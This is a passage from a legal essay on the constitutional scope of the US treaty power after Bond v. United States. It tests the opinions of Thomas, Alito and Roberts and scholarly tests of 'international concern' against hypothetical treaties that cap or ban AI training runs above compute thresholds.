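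Two of the treaties he cited complicate it. The 1785 treaty with the Cherokee provided that an American who robbed or murdered an Indian would face the same punishment as if the victim had been an American citizen. A 1782 agreement with the Netherlands required American privateers, privately owned ships with government permission to capture enemy vessels, to return recaptured Dutch ships to their original owners. Both provisions fit Thomas's description, since the victim and the shipowner were foreign, but they also show that even early treaties could govern what private Americans did when foreigners had something at stake.

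This practice covers only about a decade, when a weak Congress dealt with a few European powers and Indian nations, so it is hard to tell whether Congress avoided other subjects because it thought them forbidden or because no one had asked for a treaty on them. The Articles also expressly limited the treaty power. Commercial treaties could not stop the states from taxing foreigners as they taxed their own people, or from prohibiting imports and exports. The framers left this limit out of the Constitution, which could suggest that they wanted a power without limits on subject, since they knew how to write a limit. Thomas replied that they wanted flexibility to meet "unforeseeable varieties of intercourse with other nations." His reply is plausible, because the old restriction protected the states' trade powers and had nothing to do with whether a subject was international. On his reading,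 a topic nobody had thought of in 1788 can still be fit for a treaty.

### Madison and Hamilton

Thomas's best evidence comes from James Madison. At Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788, George Mason and Patrick Henry objected that the President and the Senate could make any treaty they liked. Madison denied that the power was "absolute and unlimited." He said in the *James Madison Speech in the Virginia Convention* that treaties exist for "the regulation of intercourse with foreign nations," a purpose he called "external." Madison was answering the question Thomas asks, and he limited the power by subject matter. But he was also trying to win a close vote and had good reason to make the power sound modest.

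The rest of the speech gives the strict version less support. Madison imagined a British king making a treaty with France that required "an internal regulation," which Parliament would then enact, and he saw nothing strange in it. To Madison, "external" described a treaty's purpose, and a treaty with such a purpose could still require changes at home. He refused to list the permitted subjects because a list would probably be defective and might leave the country unable to act where its safety depended on it. The limits he named instead were that the President and the Senate could not "dismember the empire" or give away a great essential right. He cited impeachment and the turnover of senators as checks on abuse and didn't mention courts.

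Alexander Hamilton gives Thomas weaker support. In *The Federalist* No. 75, he wrote that treaties are not rules that a sovereign makes for its subjects but "agreements between sovereign and sovereign." Thomas thought this was hard to reconcile with a power to regulate all of domestic life. But Hamilton was explaining why the treaty power is neither purely legislative nor purely executive. He was describing what kind of thing a treaty is, which does not limit its subject, since two governments can make an agreement about anything.

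Thomas also quoted Hamilton's 1796 newspaper defense of the Jay Treaty, which said that a treaty may embrace "whatever is a proper subject of compact between Nation & Nation." Thomas emphasized "proper subject." He left out a passage in the same essay, *Camillus No. 36*, where Hamilton wrote that because the Constitution specifies no objects for treaties, there is "of course" a carte blanche. Hamilton then allowed two exceptions. A treaty may not change the Constitution, for instance by transferring the legislative power to the executive, and a treaty that manifestly betrays the country's primary interests would be void. He added, "Beyond these exceptions to the Power, none occurs that can be supported." Hamilton was also writing as an advocate, this time for a treaty under attack, but it is hard to find a strict limit on subjects in this essay.

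### The Jay Treaty debate and Jefferson's manual

When President Washington asked the House for money to carry out the Jay Treaty, the representatives debated their role for a month. James Hillhouse of Connecticut said that laws on "our own internal police" were entirely outside the treaty power so far as they concerned only American citizens. He compared a treaty on such a matter to a contract in which two people try to regulate a third who never agreed to it.

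An AI company would want to quote this first, but Hillhouse's reason was that no foreign nation had "any interest or concern in that business." Where a foreign nation does have an interest, that reason no longer applies, and his conclusion may not either. His comparison is also incomplete. Two private people have no authority over a third, but a government has authority over its own citizens, and the dispute is over how much of that authority a treaty may use. Hillhouse also supported the treaty, and his modest account of the treaty power helped reassure colleagues who feared for the House's powers.

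Another member, Theodore Sedgwick, sorted treaties into those that settle differences or prevent war, those for mutual security or defense, and those that regulate dealings for mutual benefit. A reciprocal limit on a dangerous technology could fit his second category fairly easily. Madison, by then an opponent of the treaty, repeated that the power was limited. Yet in his *Speech in Congress on the Jay Treaty* he dismissed the idea that treaties and laws differ in nature, saying that they "must in their operation, be often the same." If so, the fact that a treaty works like a domestic regulation doesn't show that it is outside the treaty power.

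Thomas next cited the manual that Thomas Jefferson prepared as president of the Senate, which said that a treaty must concern the foreign nation that is party to it, or it would be "a mere nullity." This is one of four limits in the version of the manual that the House of Representatives prints with its own rules. Jefferson also thought that treaties should cover only subjects that are usually regulated by treaty and cannot be regulated otherwise, and that they could not touch the rights reserved to the states or subjects on which the House had a legislative role. He admitted that the Constitution had not defined the subjects of treaties in detail, "nor are we entirely agreed among ourselves."

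*Missouri v. Holland* rejected Jefferson's limit in favor of the states. His limit in favor of the House was already disputed when he wrote. Some people objected that it would leave very little for treaties to cover, and Jefferson answered that his exceptions would remove only small parts of two or three of the thirty-one articles in the commercial treaty with France. The limit Thomas quoted is the only one that Jefferson introduced with "It is admitted," so even people who wanted a broad treaty power apparently accepted that a treaty must concern the other party. This is valuable evidence for a thin limit, which would rule out Design D, the ban agreed with a nominal partner that has no stake in AI. It has little bearing on a treaty with China, which does have a stake.

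### Story and the Court's phrase "proper subjects"

Justice Joseph Story's 1833 commentaries on the Constitution support Thomas's view even less. As Thomas noted, Story placed treaties within the "intercourse" of sovereigns. But after listing peace, war, commerce, territory and other topics, Story added any other purposes that the "policy or interests of independent sovereigns may dictate." By that standard, limits on training runs would be a proper treaty subject if Washington and Beijing thought the limits were in their interest.

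Thomas ended with the Supreme Court's own cases. From 1890 on, the Court repeatedly said that the treaty power extends to "all proper subjects of negotiation" with foreign governments. The phrase implies that some subjects are improper but doesn't identify them, and the decisions Thomas discussed concerned familiar subjects: extradition, foreigners' inheritance of property, and the treatment of foreign residents. An 1840 version of the phrase refers to matters that had "usually been made subjects of negotiation," which would make custom the test. But custom changes, and by 2014, 190 countries had joined a treaty that required them to control toxic chemicals in private hands.

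Even the Solicitor General, arguing for the government in *Bond*, told the Court that "there may well be a line to be drawn." So there was broad agreement that some limit exists, and the dispute is over how much it excludes.

### How far the history goes

The evidence supports the lenient version reasonably well. Madison, Hillhouse and Jefferson disagreed about a great deal, but each said treaties must concern another nation. Originalist scholars, who interpret the Constitution by its meaning when adopted, differ on how much further to go. Law & Liberty's *Federalism and the Treaty Power* finds Thomas's evidence significant, while a reply published by the Tenth Amendment Center accepts mainly that the subject must genuinely concern the parties.

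The strict version depends mostly on what early treaties left out. Governments in the 1780s made few promises to each other about how they would treat their own people, and Thomas infers that the treaty power did not cover such promises. But those governments may simply not have cared about the subject. They had little reason to worry about what a private manufacturer in another country kept in its storeroom, because little of it could hurt them. Madison's refusal to list the subjects of treaties makes more sense if he expected what concerned nations to change.

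Golove and Lederman object that Thomas's view would prevent the United States from making human rights treaties and would threaten agreements on the environment, health, terrorism and kidnapping. They ask whether the framers meant to keep the country from seeking a promise that Syria's government would not poison its own people. Thomas could answer that his test would block only an American promise about Americans. But treaties are exchanges, and few governments would make such a promise to a country that could not make it in return. The objection is strong against the strict version of his test but much weaker against the lenient version, because countries plainly do deal with each other over such matters.

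Human Rights First's *The Supreme Court Issues Its Decision in Bond* goes further and denies that a clear division between domestic and international affairs still exists. Thomas acknowledged that the distinction "may not be obvious in all cases" but thought "hypothetical difficulties in line-drawing" did not excuse ignoring a constitutional limit. That is reasonable as a general principle, since courts often draw difficult lines. But Hakimi (2014) complains in *The Bond Court's Institutional Truce* that Thomas never explained why judges in particular should draw this one. An AI treaty would be among the difficult cases, and Thomas gave little guidance on how to decide them.

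### Design A and the promise not to build forts

Thomas explained *Missouri v. Holland* by saying that the birds were "creatures in international transit." The training runs that Design A, the reciprocal ban, would prohibit are not in transit. A government lawyer could reply with an example from Thomas's list, Vattel's "stipulations not to fortify certain places."

A promise like that restrains what a country does on its own land, even though nothing crosses the border. The other country wants it because a fort in the wrong place would make it less safe. Burlamaqui gives similar examples, including promises to have no strongholds in certain parts and to dismantle some towns. Grotius's example, as Thomas quotes it, concerns fortresses in the other party's territory, so it doesn't help here. If these are treaties in the ordinary sense, then entirely local conduct can be a subject of dealings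 between nations. Supporters of Design A would say that a frontier AI system is like the fort because it is a capability in one country that others have good reason to fear.

The comparison has a weakness, because the king who promised not to fortify a town made a promise about his own army, while Design A would stop a company from using its own computers for a project that no law now prohibits. Hamilton's distinction in No. 75 seems to fit the company's situation well, since a ban on private training looks like a rule from a sovereign to its subjects.

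The government could answer that Design A is an agreement between sovereigns, and that the orders to the company would come from a later act of Congress. This is true, but the same argument would allow a treaty on any domestic subject that two governments framed as a promise to legislate, including the subjects Thomas wanted to exclude.

A better answer is that the foreign country's interest doesn't depend on who owns the dangerous thing. A promise to leave a town unfortified would do little for the other country if a rich landowner could build the walls instead. This rarely came up in the eighteenth century, because governments built the important forts. But private companies do much of the building in frontier AI, and a treaty that bound only government laboratories would leave out most of what worried the other country. Burlamaqui thought that a treaty obliges a sovereign's subjects to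 do nothing contrary to it, even though it is not a law for them. Hamilton wrote in 1796 that a treaty acts on the contracting nations and on "those persons and things of each to which the contract relates." Those persons would include a company planning a training run above the threshold.

The company's best reply is that the treaties on privateers and the Cherokee gave private Americans duties because an identifiable foreigner stood to lose a ship or a life. Design A protects people abroad against a harm that may never happen, from a system that doesn't exist yet. If a general risk to foreigners is enough, treaties could also cover car exhaust and the use of antibiotics on farms. Golove and Lederman would accept that result, but Thomas might not. But governments bargained over where forts could go, even though an unbuilt fort threatens no identifiable person either.

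Design A also requires inspections. Sending Chinese inspectors into an American data center would certainly be a dealing between nations, but it would be risky for the government to rest its case on that. If two countries made a treaty on barbers' licenses, letting each inspect the other's barbershops would not make barbering an international matter. The inspections give Design A more modest support, as evidence that each country cares what private firms in the other do.

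Design A probably passes the lenient version of Thomas's test, if its factual claims about cross-border danger are right, but it fails the strict one. A judge following Thomas would have some reason to choose the lenient version, because the strict one would invalidate a central duty in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also requires governments to control private people at home. Thomas noted that no one had challenged that treaty and didn't call it invalid. Alito, who joined the historical parts of Thomas's opinion, wrote that the heart of the treaty was a valid use of the treaty power. But Thomas did describe the regulation of a nation's own citizens as a recent departure from the traditional understanding, and a company would rely heavily on that passage.

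Both sides have slightly stronger arguments under Design B, the consortium monopoly. Setting up a joint institution is clearly a dealing between nations, but taking a line of business away from American companies and giving it to that institution intrudes more deeply into domestic affairs than a cap that applies to everyone.

### Design C and the limits of the comparison

The promise not to fortify a town would match Design C, the wide ban, only if it also forbade garden walls and the teaching of military engineering. A nervous neighbor might understandably ask for both, but it is much harder to describe garden walls as a subject of dealings between nations.

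Design C adds limits on research and a ban on small runs, and the limits on research are easier to defend. Better training methods weaken the cap, and if a student in Boston publishes one, someone in another country can use it within days. A foreign government may therefore have a more direct interest in the student's paper than in most of what American companies do. The company's lawyers would point out that the student's experiment itself harms no one abroad, and that any danger would depend on later choices by several other people.

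Small training runs that have nothing to do with new methods are close to what Hillhouse meant by internal police. If a hospital trains a small model on its own scans, that concerns its patients and perhaps its state regulator. China might want such runs banned, because a total ban is easier to verify than a threshold. That gives China some interest in them, but if ease of verification were enough to make a subject international, a treaty could reach almost anything that resembles its real target.

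The outcome for Design C could therefore depend on whether a court judges the treaty as a whole or one provision at a time. Thomas never said which he would do, but in discussing the Jay Treaty, he asked whom its article on land affected. A court that did the same could uphold the cap on large runs, hesitate over the research limits, and strike down the ban on small runs. A court that judged the treaty as a whole would probably ask what its main purpose was, and might uphold the ban on small runs along with the rest.

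## Legitimate international concern: Justice Alito's test and the majority's narrow reading

In a short opinion in *Bond*, Justice Samuel Alito took up the point that Thomas left open and judged the Chemical Weapons Convention one provision at a time. He concluded that its core provisions were valid but one peripheral part was not, and no other justice in the case went that far. As Bradley (2014) points out in *Federalism, Treaty Implementation, and Political Process*, the Court has never held that a treaty exceeded the federal government's powers.

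### Alito's argument

Alito agreed with Scalia that the statute plainly covered what Bond did to her rival, so he had to decide whether Congress had the power to pass it. The government was relying on the treaty power alone. Alito adopted Thomas's historical reasons for limiting that power but stated the rule differently: treaties must address "matters of legitimate international concern."

He then applied the rule to the Convention. The control of true chemical weapons, in the usual sense of the term, is a matter of great international concern, so "the heart of the Convention" is valid. But the Convention might also oblige the United States to criminalize conduct like Bond's, which states typically regulate. To the extent that it does, Alito wrote, it exceeds the treaty power, and a statute can't be a necessary and proper way to carry out a treaty obligation that the United States had no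 power to accept.

Justice Alito's "international concern" test revived an older rule. Its best-known source is the American Law Institute's Second Restatement of foreign relations law (1965), which used the same phrase and said that a treaty must relate to the nation's external concerns and not to purely internal matters. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told a Senate subcommittee much the same in 1955. The Institute rejected the requirement in its Third Restatement (1987).

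Alito's "concern" probably covers more than Thomas's "intercourse." Bradley observes that human rights treaties matter a great deal to the international community but involve no traditional cross-border or reciprocal commitments. Such a treaty could pass Alito's test and fail the strict version of Thomas's. It is hard to judge how much more Alito's test allows, because he joined the part of Thomas's opinion that criticizes treaties of this kind. Design D, the ban agreed with a nominal partner, is hard to judge for the same reason. AI might well be a matter of international concern even though the partner has no stake in it. But Thomas's history includes Jefferson's rule that a treaty must concern the other party, and Alito could use that rule to strike the treaty down.

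Alito's remark that states typically regulate conduct like Bond's makes more sense as evidence that the conduct is not of international concern than as the test itself. If it were the test, *Missouri v. Holland* would be wrong, since states typically regulated duck hunting too, and Alito did not suggest overruling that case. Foreign governments usually don't care about conduct that local police have always dealt with. The remark would give an AI company little help, because states have no long tradition of regulating how much computation a computer may do.

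*The Treaty Problem* (2019), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, raises a broader objection. It argues that the Constitution's framers protected the states through structural safeguards, chiefly the two-thirds vote, over subject-matter limits. They did so because a broken treaty was a lawful ground for war in the eighteenth century, and they wanted the whole country to keep its promises. Alito's method is awkward on this account, because a court that cancels one provision at home does not release the United States from it abroad. In *Bond* the risk was close to zero, because the Solicitor General conceded that nobody would think Bond's prosecution, or the lack of one, could cause an international incident. The risk could be much higher if the other parties had bargained for the provision.

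### The majority's route to a similar line

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six members of the U.S. Supreme Court, avoided the constitutional question by holding that the statute did not cover Bond's conduct. He relied on the clear-statement rule, under which courts will not read a federal statute to reach purely local crime unless Congress plainly says so. The rule comes from domestic cases. The Court read a ban on gun possession by felons to require proof of a link to interstate commerce in *United States v. Bass* (1971), and it read the federal arson law to exclude a private home in *Jones v. United States* (2000). Roberts extended the rule to a statute that carries out a treaty.

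Congress seemed to have spoken plainly in its broad definition of a toxic chemical. According to a Congressional Research Service report on the case (2014), there was little doubt that Bond's conduct fell within the statute's words. Roberts found them ambiguous anyway, citing the combination of the definition's improbable breadth for the term "chemical weapon," the serious consequences of a literal reading, and the lack of any apparent need for one under a treaty about warfare and terrorism. On the government's reading, he wrote, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. He reasoned that no ordinary speaker would use the term for that or for what Bond did, though her chemicals might be chemical weapons if someone put them in a city's water supply.

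Roberts concluded that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard." He added that the government could still prosecute assassination, terrorism and "acts with the potential to cause mass suffering." Earlier defendants under the statute included a man with enough potassium cyanide to kill 450 people and another who wanted nerve gas for an attack on a federal courthouse.

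Roberts and Alito would therefore decide most cases the same way, but they differ on whether Congress can change the result. Under Roberts's reading, Congress can bring Bond's conduct within the statute by saying so clearly, and only then would the Court have to decide whether Congress has the power to do so. Under Alito's test, no wording would help, and Congress would need another power, such as its power over commerce.

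### Criticism and defense of the narrow reading

Scalia thought Roberts had reasoned backwards. In *Bass*, the Court first found the text ambiguous and then used the balance between state and federal power to choose a reading, whereas in *Bond* Roberts used that balance to make unambiguous text ambiguous. Scalia also argued that a statute's definition of a term replaces its ordinary meaning, and warned that Congress might now have to add "and we really mean it" to its definitions.

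Scalia's complaint about fair warning is more useful for thinking about AI. People need to know whether an act is a crime before they do it, and Roberts made the answer depend on both the chemical and the circumstances of its use. Detergent under the sink is not a weapon, but Scalia asked what happens if someone pours it into a neighborhood water fountain. The statute also prohibits making, stockpiling and possessing chemical weapons, and there may be no use to examine in those cases. There would never be a use to examine under a ban on AI training, since it would apply before anyone had used the system.

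Golove and Lederman agree with the result but call the scope of the majority's reading "a bit obscure." One of Roberts's examples supports that criticism. A man set off a homemade chlorine bomb in his victim's driveway, and the neighborhood had to evacuate. Roberts contrasted this prosecution with Bond's, though the attack was on one household. Golove and Lederman also note that the statute presumably still covers mass-harm crimes that take place entirely within one state and involve no foreigners. They take this as approval of a treaty that regulates internal conduct, which would greatly help Design A, the reciprocal ban on large runs. That reading is too strong, because Roberts wrote only that his opinion would not disrupt the government's authority over such crimes, without saying which constitutional power that authority comes from.

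Golove and Lederman think the Court preserved the status quo in *Bond*, while Michael Glennon and Robert Sloane (2016), in *The Sad, Quiet Death of Missouri v. Holland*, argue that the decision "hobbled" the treaty power. Bradley doubts that anyone can learn much from what the majority left out, since it neither reaffirmed nor questioned *Missouri v. Holland*.

Bradley defends the clear-statement rule because it pushes Congress to think about how far a treaty should reach at home and spares judges from setting limits on the treaty power itself. Negotiators write treaties in broad terms, partly to get many countries to agree and partly to close loopholes. Those terms make poor criminal law, especially in a country where states prosecute most crime. If Congress simply copies them into the criminal code, nobody has considered how they apply to trivial cases such as poisoning a goldfish. Bradley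 concedes Scalia's point that the rule may leave some criminal statutes too uncertain to apply, but says Congress can cure that by amending them.

This defense works best if the rule makes Congress deliberate. In *Bond's breaches*, Swaine notes that the majority sometimes seemed to look for Congress's actual intent and at other times assigned Congress an intent that it would have to overcome. He also faults all nine justices for paying too little attention to the risk that the United States would break its treaties. Bradley thinks the risk was small in *Bond*, because Pennsylvania law already prohibited the assault and the Convention does not require federal prosecution.

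### A company, a student and three drafts

Suppose the United States joins Design C, the wide ban that covers small training runs and some research, and Congress passes a statute to carry it out. A company then trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the 10^24 threshold for large runs. A student rents eight H100 chips for a day and trains a model to recognize birdsong. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so the student uses roughly 7×10^20, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

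In the simplest draft, Congress copies the treaty's language, making "frontier AI development" a crime and defining it as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters. The statute would easily cover the company's run under the clear-statement rule, because anyone would call the run frontier AI development. Under Alito's test, the run falls within the heart of the treaty if a court accepts that frontier AI endangers other countries, a claim the company would dispute.

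Under Roberts's approach, the statute probably would not cover the student. Defining "frontier AI development" to include a birdsong model is the same kind of mismatch as defining "chemical weapon" to include vinegar. But the government would have better arguments than it had against Bond. Roberts doubted that the countries in the Convention had any interest in an assault like hers, whereas the parties to Design C would have included small runs on purpose. Pennsylvania could also punish Bond, while training a birdsong model breaks no ordinary state law, so a narrow reading would leave the treaty's ban on small runs unenforced. And Roberts's rule exists mainly to protect the states' traditional responsibility for crime, which a ban on computing hardly touches. Still, Roberts said that courts must read the statute in light of federalism even if the treaty reaches further.

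Alito, by contrast, takes clear definitions as written, so he would find that the statute covers the student and then ask whether a treaty could require that. The government might compare the student to the hunter who shoots one duck, which is a small part of an international problem because enough hunters can destroy the whole flock. But birdsong models don't add up in this way, and a million of them would not make a frontier system. Unless the student is doing something else, such as testing a cheaper way to train large models, it is hard to see what legitimate concern another country has. A rival might be glad to see American students train fewer models, but wanting to hold back a competitor's universities is a doubtful basis for a treaty duty.

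In a second draft, the statute expressly prohibits any training run above 10^18 FLOP by any person, for any purpose, including runs within one state. The clear-statement rule no longer helps the student, because the text is clear. A court would have to decide whether the treaty power goes that far, and under Alito's test it probably doesn't. Hakimi predicted that Congress would avoid this situation. Expressly covering purely local conduct invites constitutional review, so Congress has good reason to stay vague. Staying vague is harder with AI than with chemicals, because a compute limit is a number, and a low enough limit plainly covers the student.

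A more careful draft would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP in one section. Another section would restrict small runs only if they test listed methods for training with less compute or are part of a larger run that someone has split up. Findings would explain how those small runs could defeat the cap. The birdsong student could then go ahead, and the remaining dispute would be about a student who tests one of the listed methods.

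Under the clear-statement rule, the findings would help to show that Congress had, in the words of *Bass*, "in fact faced" the question. Under Alito's test, declaring a local matter international would not make it so, but the findings would give a judge a reason to connect the small run with the danger abroad. Separate sections would also help the government, since Alito judges a treaty by its parts and the cap on large runs could survive even if the restriction on small ones failed.

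### How far the chemical comparison holds

Toxic chemicals and AI chips raise a similar problem because both have many lawful uses. The Convention separates lawful from unlawful mainly by purpose, so the same vial of potassium dichromate can be a laboratory supply or a weapon depending on what its owner means to do. A compute threshold separates them by quantity, which a developer can estimate in advance, and nobody reaches 10^24 FLOP by accident. This answers most of Scalia's complaint about fair warning. It also means that Design A, unlike the statute in *Bond*, covers almost nothing comparable to household chemicals.

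The chemical negotiators had reasons for not using a quantity limit, though, which the law professor David Sloss (2015), who worked on arms-control verification for the federal government, explains in *Bond v. United States: Choosing the Lesser of Two Evils*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons in war, so a country could lawfully build up a stockpile and then use it without warning. The 1993 Convention therefore also covers making and keeping toxic chemicals. It covers private owners because inspectors could not easily tell private stockpiles from government ones, and a government could seize private stockpiles. It makes no exception for small amounts because checking a limit above zero would take detailed inventories and very intrusive inspections.

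Sloss concludes that the majority misunderstood the treaty, and that the Convention requires the United States to prohibit what Bond did, though not to prosecute her in federal court. His account is also a problem for Alito. If inspectors need a total ban to check the important part of a treaty, a court that exempts minor conduct from the ban may weaken the part it means to save. Supporters of Design C could make the same argument about small training runs.

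The argument is weaker for AI. A stockpile of chemicals corresponds to a stockpile of chips, because a country that wanted to break out of the treaty would need thousands of working chips, not thousands of birdsong models. Inspectors can look for large clusters. Scher and colleagues propose this in the most detailed draft, which leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP alone, so they evidently did not think a total ban was necessary. Still, something small is not necessarily a local matter. Sloss recalls that the chemical negotiators discussed the murder of Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian defector killed in London in 1978 with an umbrella loaded with ricin. The amount of poison was tiny, but the crime was obviously of international concern.

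A threshold is also flawed because, unlike the Convention's definition, it ignores purpose. A training run for a protein or weather model could exceed 10^24 FLOP and threaten nobody. A company running it could argue, under Alito's test, that the treaty is invalid as applied to its project. The government would answer that nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training, so the cap has to cover some harmless runs to catch the dangerous ones. An exemption procedure like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft would make that answer easier to accept.

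Alito's test could also later uphold a ban that it would strike down today. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, and the parties lower the cap to match, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to the student's 7×10^20 in less than seven years. By then, a day on eight rented chips might produce a system that other countries have reason to fear. But if the statute adopted whatever threshold the treaty's technical body had set, Congress would never have voted on a limit that reached students. A court following Roberts could then hold, under the clear-statement rule, that Congress had not spoken clearly enough to make them criminals.

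## Who decides whether a subject is international

Under both Thomas's rule and Alito's, a treaty is valid only if its subject is in some sense international, but neither justice explained how a judge should decide whether it is. In *Bond* they could rely on common sense, because no foreign government cared about Carol Anne Bond's attempt to give her friend a rash. Common sense would help less with a ban on large AI training runs. Some governments may think the runs endanger everyone, others may see them as ordinary business, and an American company would tell the court that they concern nobody abroad. A judge would have to know whose opinion counts, and three law professors have given different answers to that question.

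Mike Rappaport, writing about *Bond* for Law & Liberty just after the decision, favored an objective test under which a treaty's subject must by its nature concern dealings with foreign nations. A court would determine what counts as such dealings and whether the subject qualifies, without deferring to any government's opinion.

Michael Ramsey, who wrote the Heritage Foundation essay on the Treaty Clause, prefers a test under which a treaty's subject must genuinely concern the states that sign it. Whether it does is a question of fact about those governments. If Canada genuinely cares about something, the United States can make a treaty with Canada about it, even if a judge thinks Canada's concern is foolish.

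The third test is the "intersubjective" one in Duncan Hollis's *An Intersubjective Treaty Power* (2015). Under this test, a subject is international when those responsible for a treaty share the belief that it is. Responsibility lies first with the negotiating states, then with the President and the Senate, then with Congress if the treaty needs a statute, and finally with the courts that apply it.

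If the United States and Norway promised each other that their schools would teach handwriting, the treaty would fail Rappaport's test whatever Norway thought. It would pass Ramsey's if Norway really wanted American children to learn handwriting. Hollis would expect nobody to make such a treaty, because the two governments and two-thirds of the Senate would not all think handwriting needed international regulation. But if they did make it, a court applying his test would have little reason to object.

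### Rappaport and Ramsey

Rappaport considered three views of the treaty power's scope. The first was that treaties can cover only what Congress could regulate anyway. He found no support for this in the text, because the clauses that list Congress's powers do not mention the President and the Senate making treaties. The second was that treaties can cover any subject two countries choose. He doubted this, because people who had carefully limited the rest of the federal government would hardly have let the President and the Senate escape all limits by signing an agreement. He therefore preferred the third, that treaties must keep to their traditional, international subjects, and he thought Thomas's evidence from the founding supported it.

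He acknowledged that countries today seem to care how other countries treat their own citizens. He still refused to count that as international, partly because the limit would then exclude almost nothing and partly because he doubted that people in 1788 would have counted it. He added that early treaties on such matters would be evidence against his view.

In a reply that the Tenth Amendment Center reposted, Ramsey accepted part of this argument. He agreed that a "treaty" is an agreement between nations on matters of mutual concern, so the United States cannot recruit a compliant partner (his example was Latvia) just to gain power over something at home. But he denied that only matters of concern in the 1780s qualify. In his view, people at that time understood a treaty as an agreement about whatever might concern nations "from time to time." Otherwise, he argued, there could be no treaties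 on space or air travel, and none on arms control if earlier treaties had not covered it.

Ramsey accused Thomas and Rappaport of confusing what a word means with what the framers expected to happen. The framers probably did not expect states to choose presidential electors by popular vote, but the Constitution lets state legislatures decide how to appoint them, so popular elections are valid. In the same way, the framers may have expected treaties to leave domestic matters alone because they didn't think nations would make treaties about them. They were wrong, but that doesn't change the meaning of "treaty." Ramsey thought the framers had protected the states by having state legislatures choose senators. A treaty then needed the support of senators from about two-thirds of the states, close to the three-quarters needed to amend the Constitution.

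Rappaport replied, also at Law & Liberty, that he was relying on a concept of dealings between nations, not a frozen list of subjects. People had formed that concept from the treaties they knew, and dictionaries and Madison had described treaties in terms of it. New subjects can come within it, but not merely because a government cares about them. He compared this to a constitution that allowed limits on speech only to protect people's welfare. Some people might care intensely about not being insulted, but it wouldn't follow that insults harmed their welfare in the sense the constitution meant.

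Rappaport also denied that concern about other countries' internal affairs was new. Republican France and the monarchies of Europe had gone to war partly over such concerns, yet Madison didn't describe the treaty power as unlimited. Rappaport thought that someone in 1800 who called a human rights agreement a treaty would have been stretching the word, as people do when they call welfare benefits "the new property." He acknowledged that Ramsey, unlike him, was an expert on the subject, and he called his own view tentative.

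Rappaport has a good answer to the charge that he confuses meaning with expectation, since a concept can cover things that nobody foresaw. But he didn't say what his concept includes or answer the point about arms control. Aircraft cross borders and countries share outer space, whereas a promise not to build a weapon restrains what a country does at home. If that counts as a dealing between nations because the weapon could hurt foreigners, the concept covers some purely domestic conduct, and a court would have to decide which. If it doesn't count, the test would forbid treaties that almost everyone accepts, including the promises about fortresses that Thomas himself cites as evidence.

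Ramsey's limit may be very weak because, as Rappaport pointed out, one state can care about virtually anything another state does. Ramsey could reply that a government that wants a promise from the United States usually has to give something in return, and governments don't often do that for promises about trivial subjects such as handwriting. But that would exclude only trivial treaties, not the important ones on domestic subjects that worry Rappaport.

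### Hollis's shared understanding

Hollis agrees with Thomas, Scalia and Alito that the Constitution requires a treaty's subject to be international. He argues that original meaning, historical practice, precedent, constitutional structure and prudence all support some version of the requirement, whether or not the states' reserved powers also limit treaties.

These supports vary in strength. On original meaning, Madison and Jefferson both said that a treaty must concern another nation. The precedents are weaker, because the Supreme Court has never used its phrase about "proper subjects" of negotiation to strike down a treaty. The structural argument resembles Rappaport's, that a government of limited powers should not have one unlimited power, and it could equally support a limit that protects the states. The prudential argument is that such a requirement would let a court reject an abusive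 treaty without overruling *Missouri v. Holland*.

Hollis disagrees with the justices about treaty practice. He thinks they were looking for a fixed line between international and domestic matters, and the record of American treaties does not show one. Governments once thought human rights were unsuitable for treaties but now make many treaties about them. The United States once made treaties with Native American nations but no longer considers them a suitable subject for treaties. He concludes that no issue is purely domestic for all time.

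Hollis also says that the answer can differ between stages. In *Bond*, no justice thought the Chemical Weapons Convention lacked an international subject, but all nine thought that either Bond's prosecution or the application of the statute to her was not an international matter. The Senate can draw similar distinctions earlier by attaching reservations, which decline part of a treaty's obligations.

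When Hollis announced the article on the blog Opinio Juris, a commenter objected that if there is a treaty, its subject is of international concern, "period." This is a serious problem for the test as a rule for judges. Hollis says that negotiating a treaty "necessarily implies a shared belief" that its subject deserves international regulation. By the time a company sues, the President and the Senate have also shown that belief by ratifying the treaty, and Congress by passing the statute. If judges defer to them, the requirement doesn't limit the treaty power. If judges may disagree, they need a reason, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't come from Rappaport's concept of international dealings or Ramsey's question about the parties' real interests.

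Hollis could fairly answer that the requirement has most of its effect before any case reaches court, because governments never make most of the treaties that would fail it. That is a good explanation of why the treaty power has not taken over American domestic law, but it leaves open how a judge should rule on the unusual treaty that would fail the requirement and is made anyway.

### From Hughes to the Fourth Restatement

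The phrase "international concern" owes much of its influence to a 1929 talk to the American Society of International Law by Charles Evans Hughes, a former secretary of state who became Chief Justice the next year. Hughes said the treaty power exists "to deal with foreign nations with regard to matters of international concern." He thought the country could make any agreement about its international relations unless the Constitution expressly prohibited it. But he said there "might be ground for implying a limitation" if the government used treaties to control matters that normally belong to the states and have nothing to do with foreign relations. In his view, treaties were not meant to make "laws for the people of the United States in their internal concerns."

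Hughes was cautious ("might," "it may be assumed"), and he was not deciding a case. He also did not think a subject was unfit for a treaty merely because states usually regulated it. His opinion for the Court in *Santovincenzo v. Egan* (1931) concerned a treaty on the property of foreigners who died in the United States, although inheritance is normally a matter of state law.

After the Second World War, the kind of treaty that Hughes had warned about became a practical possibility. *The Treaty Makers and the Law Makers* (Henkin 1959) describes how nations had begun negotiating what were in effect uniform laws about their own labor standards, their citizens' rights and crimes committed on their territory. Louis Henkin was a law professor who had spent ten years at the State Department and written a book on how American law would treat arms control and inspection.

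The Bricker Amendment, named for Senator John Bricker of Ohio, was the main response. The key sentence of the 1953 version, as quoted in Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*, would have given a treaty domestic effect "only through legislation which would be valid in the absence of treaty." That would have reversed *Missouri v. Holland*. Courts would also no longer have needed to decide which subjects were international, because a treaty could have changed domestic law only where Congress already had the power to change it. A weaker version fell one vote short in the Senate in 1954.

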